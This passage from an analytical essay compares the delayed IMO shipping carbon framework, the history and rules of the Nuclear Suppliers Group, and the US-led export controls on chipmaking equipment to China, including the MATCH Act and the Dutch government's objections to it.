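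On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports 57 votes for, 49 against and 21 abstentions. Some states that had supported the framework in April voted for the delay. Greece and Cyprus abstained although the EU supported the framework. The Bahamas and Antigua and Barbuda, which *US threats disrupt IMO net zero decision-making* describes as heavily reliant on US trade, also abstained.

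The large ship registries had more influence than their one vote each gave them, because states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn an IMO decision by objecting in writing. Supporters could therefore have won the vote and still seen the rule overturned. Liberia has 16 per cent of the world's registered tonnage and the Bahamas almost 4 per cent, and the Journal of Commerce reports that both reversed their support under US pressure.

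Fewer states changed their minds about the policy than voted for the delay. China voted for the delay but still backs the framework. Oil producers had their own reasons to oppose it, and some delegates thought it lacked the majority needed for adoption anyway. Others told Argus that outside pressure contributed more to the adjournment than the text did.

A year's delay did not restore the coalition. E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax* reported that before talks resumed in April 2026, US officials drafted a diplomatic message urging governments to abandon the framework. Its supporters kept it on the agenda. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) cites researchers at University College London as saying that most of the states that spoke at a working group in November still favoured the framework's basic design. But the IMO held no adoption vote when it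 met again from 30 November.

Governments instead approved a weaker text as the basis for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the new text replaces the two tiers with a single limit that would split into two at an unspecified date. The text also leaves the targets open and would let companies invest in clean shipping projects and earn returns on them, instead of paying into the fund. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, rather than in 2027. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026) describes the original framework as technically still under consideration, but its adoption in that form looks increasingly unlikely. Negotiators are due to meet again in April 2027.

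Unlike the outsiders in Hagen and Schneider's model, the United States threatened retaliation before the coalition had imposed anything. Supporters could avoid the US penalties by agreeing to wait, so the United States apparently secured the delay without imposing any.

### Substitutes, market share and the strongest economy

Cheap substitutes lower a coalition's tipping point, but shipping does not yet have an equivalent of the CFC replacements. Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026) gives October prices in Singapore of $22.78 per gigajoule for conventional fuel and $48.47 for sustainable methanol, and low-carbon fuels make up less than 1 per cent of what ships burn.

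Regulation is partly responsible for the development of substitutes. DuPont shelved its search for CFC replacements around 1980, when new controls seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as negotiations advanced. Fuel producers now face the same uncertainty about demand. Industry support does not explain the different outcomes for ozone and shipping, because the shipping industry also wanted a global rule. Schuler reports that 107 shipping organisations urged governments to agree on one before the 2026 meeting.

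A coalition's market share determines whether outsiders can sell elsewhere. The Montreal Protocol's parties started with at least two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances, so a non-party's remaining market was small and shrinking. The EU is one large buyer among several, which is enough to influence Türkiye, because it sells heavily to the EU, but other exporters can send their cleaner goods to the EU and their dirtier goods elsewhere.

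The strongest economy, the United States, pushed for the ozone treaty from inside the coalition in 1987 but opposed the shipping rule from outside in 2025. One cannot tell from these two cases alone which condition mattered most, because all the conditions favoured the ozone treaty and most worked against the shipping rule. The EU's carbon charge helps to separate them, since it went ahead without American participation or cheap substitutes for most of the goods it covers. The EU could impose the charge without any foreign government's vote, and any country that retaliates faces the whole EU market. The IMO, by contrast, needed the consent of dozens of states that each faced the United States alone. The United States may also tolerate the charge only while it stays narrow, because the proposed extension could expose US exports worth $46.2 billion a year.

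The Montreal ban worked on chemicals and appliances that countries wanted to trade. A government that wants a weapon for its own use would lose no exports under such a ban, so a coalition has to penalise its other trade or withhold the materials needed to build the weapon.

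## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the states it tried to stop

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is an informal group of 48 governments that agree on which nuclear goods to export and on what terms. It is a denial coalition for the five members that keep nuclear weapons, and closer to a restraint coalition for the rest, which have renounced them. It aims to raise d, the share of an outsider's gain that denial removes.

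### India's test and the price of French participation

India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. Canada had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the heavy water it needed. According to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), Canada had not attached safeguards, which are inspections and accounting to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. This was partly because the deal predated the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out safeguards.

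The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 already barred its parties from exporting nuclear material or specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards applied. A committee of suppliers under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, had been working out since 1971 which equipment this covered. But neither India nor France, a major exporter, had joined the treaty.

The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how the US Secretary of State came to propose a new group of nuclear suppliers. Kissinger told his staff that any new nuclear power would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States, so those countries ought to share the work of stopping it. He did not want Americans to "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote". Given the choice, he preferred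 a discreet meeting of the most advanced suppliers to a large public conference.

The effort then depended heavily on France. A US government report had warned in March 1974 that other exporters might ignore common rules if they expected France to undercut them. West Germany would attend only if all the key suppliers did, and American officials thought Japan was unlikely to join without the French. France disliked the spread of nuclear weapons too, but feared that poorer countries would accuse it of joining a cartel.

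Kissinger won the French over in April 1975 by promising that the group would decide by consensus, meet informally and confidentially, and make no decisions affecting existing contracts. Seven governments met in London that month: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. French officials predicted that the result would be the lowest common denominator, and the State Department's George Vest agreed that this was in the nature of such talks.

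Because the group had promised to decide by consensus, France was able to block its most important proposed rule. Canada wanted suppliers to insist on full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of every nuclear facility in the buyer's country. France would accept safeguards only on the exported goods and the material they produced. Under the French rule, a country could buy an inspected reactor while it built a bomb using an uninspected one. Stewart found a British estimate from 1975 that four of the seven suppliers supported the full-scope rule and two more would follow if France did. France refused, so the seven left the rule out of the guidelines they agreed on that autumn.

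The promise about existing contracts protected two of the sales that most worried Washington: a French plant for Pakistan that would separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, and a West German package for Brazil. Governments had to deal with these sales bilaterally. France agreed to cancel the Pakistani plant in 1977, which might have been harder to arrange if Kissinger had left France out.

### How the rules work

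The IAEA published the guidelines in February 1978. Their present form is the result of several later rounds of additions. The Group's official account, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), describes the main parts:

- The trigger list covers goods made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors, fuel and enrichment equipment. Exporting one of them "triggers" a requirement for safeguards in the receiving country.
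- The conditions of supply require the buyer's government to promise not to make explosives, to guard the goods against theft, and not to pass on sensitive items without the seller's consent. Since 1992 a buyer without nuclear weapons must also have full-scope safeguards.
- The dual-use list, also added in 1992, covers goods with ordinary industrial uses that could help to make a bomb, such as certain machine tools and lasers.
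- A catch-all clause from 2004 gives governments a basis for controlling goods on neither list if they may be meant for a weapons programme.
- Denial notices tell the other members when a government has refused to allow a dual-use export. Members should consult that government before they approve a similar sale.

The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* describes the "no-undercut" practice that accompanies the notices. Members are expected not to make a sale that another member has refused. This makes it easier for the first government to refuse, because it need not fear that a competitor in another member state will take the business.

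A calculation with invented numbers shows why the notices matter. Suppose a programme needs a part that firms in ten countries can make, and each government has an independent 90 per cent chance of blocking the sale. The chance that all ten block it is only 35 per cent. The odds of stopping the programme improve when one government's refusal alerts the other nine. They also improve if the programme needs several such parts. If it needs five, there is an 88 per cent chance that all ten governments block at least one of them. Refusals cannot stop a programme that learns to make the parts at home.

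None of these rules is binding in international law. Each government writes them into its own export laws and decides for itself on each licence, and the Group has no penalty for a member that breaks them. In January 2001 Russia shipped nuclear fuel to India although, according to the Arms Control Association, 32 of the Group's 34 members had declared that this would contradict Russia's commitments. The other members could complain, or punish Russia in their dealings outside the Group, but they could not stop the shipment.

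### Pakistan buys what the lists left out

The full group met for the last time that decade in September 1977. Members still had work they wanted to do, but France opposed more meetings, partly because it expected developing countries to resent them. President Carter's administration had become preoccupied with plutonium separation and moved the argument to an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the official in charge, later told Stewart that the study was a way of putting off the question of full-scope safeguards.

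Pakistan was meanwhile taking a different route, using centrifuge designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan had obtained from Urenco, a European uranium company. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the isotope that a bomb needs. Khan returned to Pakistan in 1975 to run its enrichment programme, and used his contacts among Urenco's suppliers to buy components in Europe. Many of these components were ordinary industrial goods that were not on the trigger list.

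British officials noticed in 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for inverters, devices that regulate the electricity supplied to a motor. Lifts use them, but a few types run at the high frequencies that centrifuges require. Britain did not decide to control their export until late 1978. A trade official accepted the decision reluctantly, worried about its effect on other British exports and doubtful that it would work. Pakistan had working centrifuges by the time Britain asked five countries known to make inverters to control them too, and approached six more that might make them. Britain did not approach others, including the Soviet Union, China, India and Israel.

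Stewart argues that regular meetings would probably have given suppliers a place to agree on such controls sooner. That is plausible, but meetings alone would not have removed the obstacles he documents. The members had avoided serious discussion of dual-use goods while they were still meeting, France preferred informal contacts, and Britain was wary of giving the Soviet Union an opening in Pakistan. Every member would also have had to agree to any new list.

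Pakistan's purchasing network later became a sales network that, according to Sood (2018), in *India and non-proliferation export control regimes*, reached Iran, North Korea and Libya. By then Khan's associates were buying from established firms and also using middlemen in Dubai and workshops in several countries, including Group members Turkey and South Africa and non-member Malaysia. In October 2003 the United States and its partners diverted a ship that was carrying Malaysian-made centrifuge parts to Libya, and Libya renounced its weapons programme that December. Intelligence about the network had allowed them to stop a shipment that export lists and licences had not, since a workshop's staff can make a part without knowing or asking what it is for.

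### Iraq and the reforms of 1992

Iraq exposed a gap in the rules for states inside the NPT. It had promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections of the facilities it declared, but it secretly bought uncontrolled dual-use goods and used them to make equipment that suppliers would not have sold it. France had also sold Iraq a research reactor, which Israel bombed in 1981. The full extent of Iraq's weapons programme came to light only with the Gulf War of 1991. The war and the inspections that followed ended the programme, so it is hard to count Iraq as a success for supply controls.

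The discovery revived the Group. Members met in The Hague in March 1991 for the first time in almost fourteen years, and a working group produced a dual-use list within about a year. The working group's chairman, Carlton Thorne, insisted that officials had known about the problem long before Iraq, and said the war supplied the political support for a quick agreement.

In April 1992 the members also adopted full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply, seventeen years after Canada had pressed for them. Stewart attributes this largely to France's decision in 1991 to join the NPT. Once every member was a party to the treaty, the condition did not threaten trade inside the Group. Many members, including the United States, already applied some version of it on their own. The coalition adopted its strictest rule when its members had little left to lose by it, which is consistent with the earlier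 finding that large coalitions agree most easily on commitments that demand little of their members.

### What denial achieved

India had exploded its first nuclear device before the Group existed, so supply controls could only limit what followed. The United States cut off fuel for the nuclear power station at Tarapur, and other international projects ended. Sood, a former Indian ambassador, describes how some of the country's nuclear scientists became so committed to self-reliance that they regarded any talk of importing technology as heresy. India did not test again until 1998, but the 24-year gap is poor evidence that the controls delayed it, because Indian governments also had political reasons not to test. The controls more obviously harmed civilian nuclear power, which the Group said it did not want to obstruct.

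It is even harder to credit denial with getting states to give up their programmes. South Korea dropped plans to buy a French plutonium-separation plant in 1976 after pressure from the United States, on which it depended for its defence. South Africa built weapons in secret and dismantled them before the end of apartheid. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited their weapons from the Soviet Union, so they had never needed to buy the means of making them. All five states now belong to the Group, as do Argentina and Brazil, which its members once worried about supplying. Denial may have made some of these decisions easier by making it harder to continue, but each government also had strong reasons of its own.

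In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig used data from the second half of the twentieth century to test whether sensitive nuclear assistance helps states acquire nuclear weapons. He counted three kinds of assistance: help with weapon design, transfers of bomb-grade material, and help building plants for enrichment or plutonium separation. States that received such assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, even after he controlled for their security and economic circumstances. This supports the Group's special caution about those technologies. But governments that badly want a bomb are also the most likely to seek help, and controlling for the threats they face only partly separates the effect of help from the effect of motive.

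Matthew Fuhrmann found a wider problem in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), which studied peaceful nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian assistance were more likely to begin weapons programmes, particularly if they faced security threats, and more likely to complete them. If he is right, even trade that meets all the Group's conditions carries some risk, because it builds up expertise and industries that a later government could use for weapons, and safeguards that track nuclear material cannot remove that expertise.

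R. Scott Kemp doubts that suppliers can control the centrifuge route at all. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he examined the history of centrifuge programmes and the skills they required. He concluded that many states, including developing ones, could build simple machines good enough for a weapons programme without foreign help. On this view, nuclear weapons have not spread further mostly because few governments have wanted them enough. Pakistan bought a great deal abroad, but that does not prove it had to, since a state that could make a part may still buy it because buying is faster.

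Lisa Langdon Koch's *Frustration and Delay* (2019) gives a more favourable account of supply controls by studying their effects on programmes they fail to stop. Governments that cannot buy what they want must find substitutes, develop parts themselves or choose a less efficient route, and political circumstances may change during the delay. This is compatible with most of Kemp's argument, because a state may be able to build centrifuges alone but take years longer than it would with help. The usefulness of controls to a supplier coalition therefore depends on how long the delay lasts and whether anybody uses it to change the outsider's mind. Pakistan had already made its main purchases when controls arrived, so the coalition gained little from them.

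### The waiver for India

In July 2005 the United States agreed to work towards full civilian nuclear trade with India, which still had nuclear weapons and rejected the NPT. India would separate its civilian and military facilities, open the civilian ones to safeguards, continue its pause in testing and bring its export controls into line with the Group's. Because its military facilities would remain closed to inspectors, the sales would break the 1992 rule unless the Group granted an exemption.

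American negotiators met more resistance than they expected when the Group, then 45 members, discussed an exemption for India in August 2008. *Nuclear exporters continue to mull India trade ban* (2008), an Associated Press report in the Tehran Times, named Austria, Switzerland, Norway, Ireland and New Zealand among the doubters. Several countries wanted India to lose its privileges automatically if it tested another weapon, but India and the United States wanted no conditions. Because the Group decided by consensus, any one of the doubters could have blocked the exemption for good.

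The Group approved the waiver in September 2008, after what Sood describes as many phone calls at the highest level between capitals. The News International's *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a Pakistani commentary, says that Washington pressured other members. The *India NSG Exemption* (2008) allows sales to India's safeguarded civilian facilities. Members must report the sales they approve, and they can call a meeting if circumstances require it. Members with doubts could therefore discuss another Indian nuclear test if one took place, but they had no guarantee that sales would stop.

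A veto gives a state little power if using it means standing alone against the United States. The states that supported the shipping charge also found it hard to oppose the United States in 2025. In the India case, however, the pressure came from the member that had founded the coalition and was directed at the coalition's central rule.

Supporters argued that the agreement brought India closer to the non-proliferation system. Sood maintains that its purpose was to build a new relationship between two large democracies, not to sell reactors. American companies gained little from it for many years. ETV Bharat's *Strong Supply Chains, Talent Make India Perfect Partner For US* (2026) explains that a 2010 Indian law made suppliers liable for accidents, which kept foreign firms away until India recently relaxed the law.

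Critics saw the waiver as a reward for the country whose test had led to the Group's creation. Fuel imported for civilian reactors could also free India's own uranium for weapons. In the compliance inequality, the waiver lowered s for everyone else, because it showed that a state could keep its weapons and eventually get the benefits reserved for those who complied. How much this mattered in practice is uncertain. India waited 34 years, and it was a large democracy that Washington wanted as a partner, so few other governments could expect the same treatment.

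### China's reactors in Pakistan

When China joined the Group in 2004, it said it would complete its existing commitments to Pakistan, including a second reactor at Chashma, and the other members accepted this. New sales would break the Group's rules because Pakistan does not have full-scope safeguards. China went on to supply more reactors, which it also presented as existing obligations. Sood points out that the agreements for the third and fourth reactors at Chashma dated from 2009, and that China announced three more reactors only in 2013. Inspections cover these plants but not the rest of Pakistan's programme.

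Sood writes that the Group could do nothing but accept China's sales to Pakistan. He is an Indian critic of China, but the dates support his account of the sales, and the Group's rules gave it no way to make China stop. The United States had just obtained a waiver for its own partner, India, which can hardly have strengthened the members' position. It is less clear that the waiver caused the sales, because China had been helping Pakistan's nuclear programme since long before it joined the Group.

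Including China was attractive for the same reason as including France in 1975: a large supplier outside the Group can sell what members refuse to sell. Once inside, however, such a supplier may follow the rules for most customers but insist on an exception for one, and it can veto future changes.

China has used that veto against India. India applied to join in 2016, with American support, and Pakistan applied at about the same time. The Group weighs whether an applicant belongs to the NPT or a similar treaty, among other factors, but does not strictly require membership. China argued that the Group should first agree on criteria for all states outside the treaty, without making a special case of India. The argument fits the Group's stated principles, but it also protects Pakistan, because India could veto Pakistan's admission if India entered alone.

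The Arms Control Association reports that every member except China supported India in 2016. But The News International also names Switzerland and Austria as opponents, and CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, attributes the continuing delay to China and some European states. China's firm refusal probably spared hesitant governments from opposing India openly.

Ten years later, India is still not a member. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) listed 48 members in its slides for an NPT conference in May 2026, the same number as in 2016. India continues to collect endorsements, some of them cautious. In June 2026, Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to Indian membership in a joint statement, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. The waiver already gives India access to most of the trade it wants,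 but membership would add recognition and a say in the rules.

### The charge of discrimination

India condemned both the NPT and the suppliers' rules long before it wanted to join the group. The NPT recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1967, and in India's view does little to make them disarm. The suppliers then added restrictions that no wider body of states had negotiated. Indian governments in the 1970s and 1980s called this technology denial and a form of neo-colonialism, believing it kept developing countries from useful civilian technology while the existing powers enlarged their own arsenals. India also complained that the rules hurt its civilian programme while China's help to Pakistan continued.

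The suppliers reply that the guidelines apply to members and non-members alike. Most members have no complete fuel industry and must give the same assurances as everyone else when they import. According to the Group's official account, members have refused few requests from NPT parties, and almost all refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. In its 2026 slides, the Group promises a "common, non-discriminatory standard".

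This is a fair answer for states that have given up nuclear weapons, since an importer such as Japan faces the same conditions whether or not it belongs to the Group. It doesn't answer India's complaint about the five recognised powers, because the full-scope condition exempts them. Stewart's documents show that this exemption was deliberate. In 1975 Britain wanted guidelines that didn't affect its status as a nuclear-weapon state, and in the early 1990s its defence ministry worried that dual-use controls might interfere with supplies for its own bombs. The 2008 waiver made the standard harder to defend, because India received terms that Pakistan and Israel did not.

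France opposed full-scope safeguards in 1975 and further meetings in 1977 partly because it feared causing resentment, and that fear contributed to the gaps that Pakistan and Iraq exploited. Yet the rules have spread despite the resentment. Since 2004 the UN Security Council has required every state to have export controls against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* notes that many governments outside the Group follow its guidelines. These include India, which has undertaken to apply the Group's export rules but still cannot join.

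## How the US-led chip export coalition holds its allies

The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and several other governments restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. They form a denial coalition, because their own companies are still rapidly developing the AI that the governments hope to slow in China. It is the largest current test, in economic terms, of whether governments can enforce such a policy together. The coalition has no treaty and takes no votes. Each government applies its own export law, and the United States increasingly threatens to apply American law to allied companies whose governments have looser rules.

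### COCOM and the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a similar coalition to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, began work in 1950 and eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The members agreed on lists of military, nuclear and industrial goods, and a member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country generally needed the consent of all the others. This gave COCOM more control over individual sales than the Nuclear Suppliers Group has, though each government still enforced the rules on its own companies.

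In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of the electronics firm Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines for shaping ship propellers. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the controllers. More precise propellers make submarines quieter and harder to track. COCOM's rules barred the sale, so Toshiba Machine described the machines to Japanese officials as a simpler model. A former employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to COCOM in late 1985, but Toshiba Machine denied the allegation and Japanese officials at first accepted the denial.

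The sale became public in 1987. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years, and barred their parent companies from US government contracts for the same period. Japan raised its penalties for illegal exports and hired more licensing staff. How much the sale harmed the West is uncertain, since Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

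American pressure had been much less effective in 1982, when President Reagan tried to obstruct a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. He extended US controls to the foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to European firms that made equipment under American licences. European governments, including Britain and France, ordered companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the controls within five months. The allies had rejected these American controls, whereas Japan accepted the rule that Toshiba Machine broke.

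COCOM closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia, changes its lists by consensus and gives members no veto over one another's sales. The United States therefore turned to the few governments whose companies make the machines essential for chipmaking.

### The chip supply chain

A firm such as Nvidia designs an AI chip, and TSMC in Taiwan usually manufactures it. A packaging plant then joins it to high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that supply data quickly. At several stages, a few companies supply nearly all of what the rest of the industry needs.

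| Input | Main suppliers | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan |
| Machines that coat wafers and develop the printed patterns | Tokyo Electron | Japan |
| Deposition, etching and inspection machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
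| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. EUV light has a much shorter wavelength than DUV light, so it can print finer patterns. Immersion DUV machines improve on ordinary ones by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Chinese chipmakers have no EUV machines, but they can make AI chips with immersion DUV by exposing the same layer several times, at higher cost and with more defective chips.

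This concentration keeps the coalition small. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments can together withhold most of the essential machines, while a climate club needs dozens of members. The concentration also makes each of the three hard to replace. No American company makes competitive lithography machines, so the United States cannot keep them from China without Dutch and Japanese help. Its leverage over the Dutch and Japanese comes from the parts and software that American firms supply to their companies. ASML, for example, gets light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego.

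### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

An extraterritorial rule is a national law applied to the conduct of foreign firms in foreign countries. The one at issue here is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Suppose that ASML builds an immersion DUV machine in the Netherlands and wants to ship it to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. The machine never enters the United States. To see whether ASML needs American permission, its lawyers would work through five questions:

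1. Does the machine contain controlled American parts? Normally these must exceed 25 per cent of the value of a foreign product before US law covers its sale to China. The US government can lower this "de minimis" threshold to zero for particular goods, so that a single part is enough.
2. If not, did American technology help to make it? The foreign direct product rule covers goods made directly from US software or technology, or in a plant whose main equipment came from them. Since December 2024 the version for chipmaking machines has also covered a machine that contains a chip made this way. Nearly every chip factory uses American tools, so this takes in nearly every modern machine.
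3. Who will receive it? The rule applies only to certain destinations and buyers. An advanced Chinese factory qualifies, but a TSMC factory in Taiwan does not.
4. Is the exporting country exempt? The December 2024 version exempts the Netherlands and Japan, so in this example the Dutch government would decide under Dutch law.
5. If there is no exemption, will the US Commerce Department grant a licence? For a sale like this one it would normally refuse.

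American officials cannot stop a shipment at a Dutch port, but they can fine ASML, prosecute employees who come within reach of US courts, or cut the company off from American parts and customers. A complete cut-off would also hurt Intel, Micron and TSMC's plant in Arizona, which need ASML's machines. Barrett's point that severe punishments are less credible therefore applies to allies too, although the United States can impose many smaller penalties.

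### Persuasion, pressure and exemptions

The Dutch government stopped EUV sales to China in 2019 after American lobbying. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter, reports that one machine's American content was below the threshold then in force, so Washington could not block the sale itself. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, American officials shared an intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed.

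On 7 October 2022 the United States went much further, restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It also barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence. The allies did not yet have matching rules, so Chinese buyers could move some orders to Dutch and Japanese firms. The *South China Morning Post*'s "Dutch respond to US-China policy with own plan" describes months of American talks with both governments to close that gap.

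In a March 2023 letter to the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government concluded that national and international security required wider controls on chipmaking equipment. Japan's new rules took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September. The Dutch rules require a licence for machines that use a specified technology or exceed a performance threshold, according to CSIS, an American think tank that translated them. Unlike the American controls, they do not single out China.

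The United States then used its own law to cover two ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, that the Dutch rules had left out. In October 2023 it set the de minimis threshold at zero for certain DUV machines, including these two, going to advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Netherlands extended its rules to both models and took over the licensing from Washington. Amuse on X cites this as proof that flexible diplomacy works. It is at least as good an example of pressure, because the Dutch acted only after the United States had claimed jurisdiction.

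The December 2024 rules turned this into a general bargain. They added more equipment, about 140 Chinese organisations and high-bandwidth memory to the controls, and extended the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made machines. The rules exempted about thirty countries from this extension, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan. An exemption counts towards s in the compliance inequality, because an ally can expect to lose it if its own controls weaken.

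In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration introduced a worldwide framework for chip exports, known as the "AI diffusion" framework. It would have given 18 close partners nearly free access to advanced AI chips, capped sales to most other countries, and blocked sales to China and other arms-embargoed states. The capped group included Poland and Portugal, both members of NATO and the EU. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, arguing in part that it demoted dozens of friendly countries to second-class status.

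The Trump administration then built a looser group, Pax Silica, to secure supply chains from minerals to data centres. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its declaration with the United States in December 2025, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed early in 2026. The Netherlands, home to ASML, and Taiwan, home to TSMC, took part in the launch without signing. The declaration is a statement of shared aims and does not oblige anyone to refuse a sale to China.

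### The servicing gap and the MATCH Act

American toolmakers need a licence to service their machines in advanced Chinese factories, but Dutch and Japanese companies do not. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls this a major gap in the controls, since ASML and Tokyo Electron can maintain equipment in factories known to make advanced chips, even equipment that new rules would bar them from selling today. Lithography machines need regular repairs, software updates and adjustment, so ending this servicing would gradually reduce what China can make with machines it already owns.

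Chinese firms have also bought many DUV machines. *Hindustan Times' Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024. One estimate puts the total in Chinese factories at 340 or more, over twice the number at the end of 2023, so most of them were added after the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect. But some of the machines make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, and the allies had never agreed to stop selling machines for that purpose.

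Members of Congress responded with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), known as the MATCH Act. They introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and senators introduced their own version six days later. The House bill had sponsors from both parties, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records a vote of 36 to 8 in its favour on 22 April.

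The House bill as introduced sets a timetable that starts on the day it becomes law:

- At once, US officials begin talks with every allied country that makes the covered equipment.
- Within 60 days, they list the equipment and the Chinese factories that the controls must cover.
- Within 90 days, they brief Congress on the talks and on incentives that might persuade allies to adopt the controls.
- By day 150, they either certify that all the allied suppliers have equivalent controls or name those that do not. For the countries they name, they must extend American controls to the equipment.

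Officials may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an allied government is taking concrete and verifiable steps. An ally that later adopts all the controls can get the American ones lifted. If it weakens its rules again, officials must restore the American controls within 60 days of finding out. The act expires after five years.

The bill covers all immersion DUV machines, whatever their performance, along with other equipment that China cannot yet make in volume at a comparable quality. It extends US jurisdiction to foreign machines with any controlled American content, and to those containing chips presumed to depend on US technology. It also covers servicing, including remote software updates and training, at the factories of named companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and requires officials to refuse licences for those factories. It exempts existing factories in China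 whose owners are based elsewhere, including Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory plants.

Legislators softened parts of the bill as it advanced. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that an amendment dropped a blanket ban on one type of etching machine. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Senate version that requires unilateral controls only if diplomacy is exhausted and further delay would materially undermine US security.

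### The Dutch attempt to stop it

ASML's sales to China have already fallen. China accounted for 29.1 per cent of the company's net sales in 2025, according to Zhang, and ASML expects about 20 per cent in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is still at risk.

The Dutch government has objected mainly to the American claim of authority over Dutch exports. In *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma 2026), written answers to parliament in May, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma accepted that uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology were a security concern, but insisted that each country is responsible for its own export law. He also said that EU rules treat destinations alike and require governments to judge each application on its merits, while the MATCH Act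 would require them to refuse nearly every application for certain countries. To satisfy Congress, the Netherlands would have to change how it judges applications as well as which machines it controls.

Dutch ministers raised the bill during the royal couple's visit to the United States in the spring, and Sjoerdsma returned in June to meet Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress. In November the sponsors tried to attach the bill to the annual defence authorisation act, which almost always passes. Sjoerdsma told parliament that removing the bill from the defence act was now his main priority, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), a report by China's state news agency. Ten Dutch lawmakers proposed a motion asking the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions.

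The Commission's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, largely did so after EU trade ministers met on 30 November. Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reports that he defended European controls as effective and insisted there was "no leakage". His claim and the American complaint are compatible, because European companies that service Chinese factories with their governments' permission are not evading any European rule.

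Support from other European governments was more cautious. *UA.News' EU backs Netherlands in dispute with US over ASML equipment maker*, relaying the South China Morning Post, names France and Ireland among the countries that backed the Dutch. But the French trade minister did not want to rush into a position while Congress was still considering the bill, and a Polish minister urged both sides to cooperate on China. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer agreed to keep talking but stressed that the initiative came from Congress. *UA.News' Netherlands rejects US attempt to restrict ASML sales to China* reports concern in Germany because ZEISS makes the lenses and mirrors in ASML's machines.

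None of these governments publicly threatened to retaliate. The EU has a statute that can forbid European firms from obeying listed foreign laws, and a newer instrument against economic coercion. Sjoerdsma acknowledged in his June answers to parliament, *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma (Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking)* (Sjoerdsma 2026), that European law offers ways to soften the effect of such rules, but he declined to discuss using them. A ban on obeying the MATCH Act might leave ASML worse off, since the company would face European penalties for complying and American ones for refusing. China has given itself powers to punish foreign firms that help carry out extraterritorial laws.

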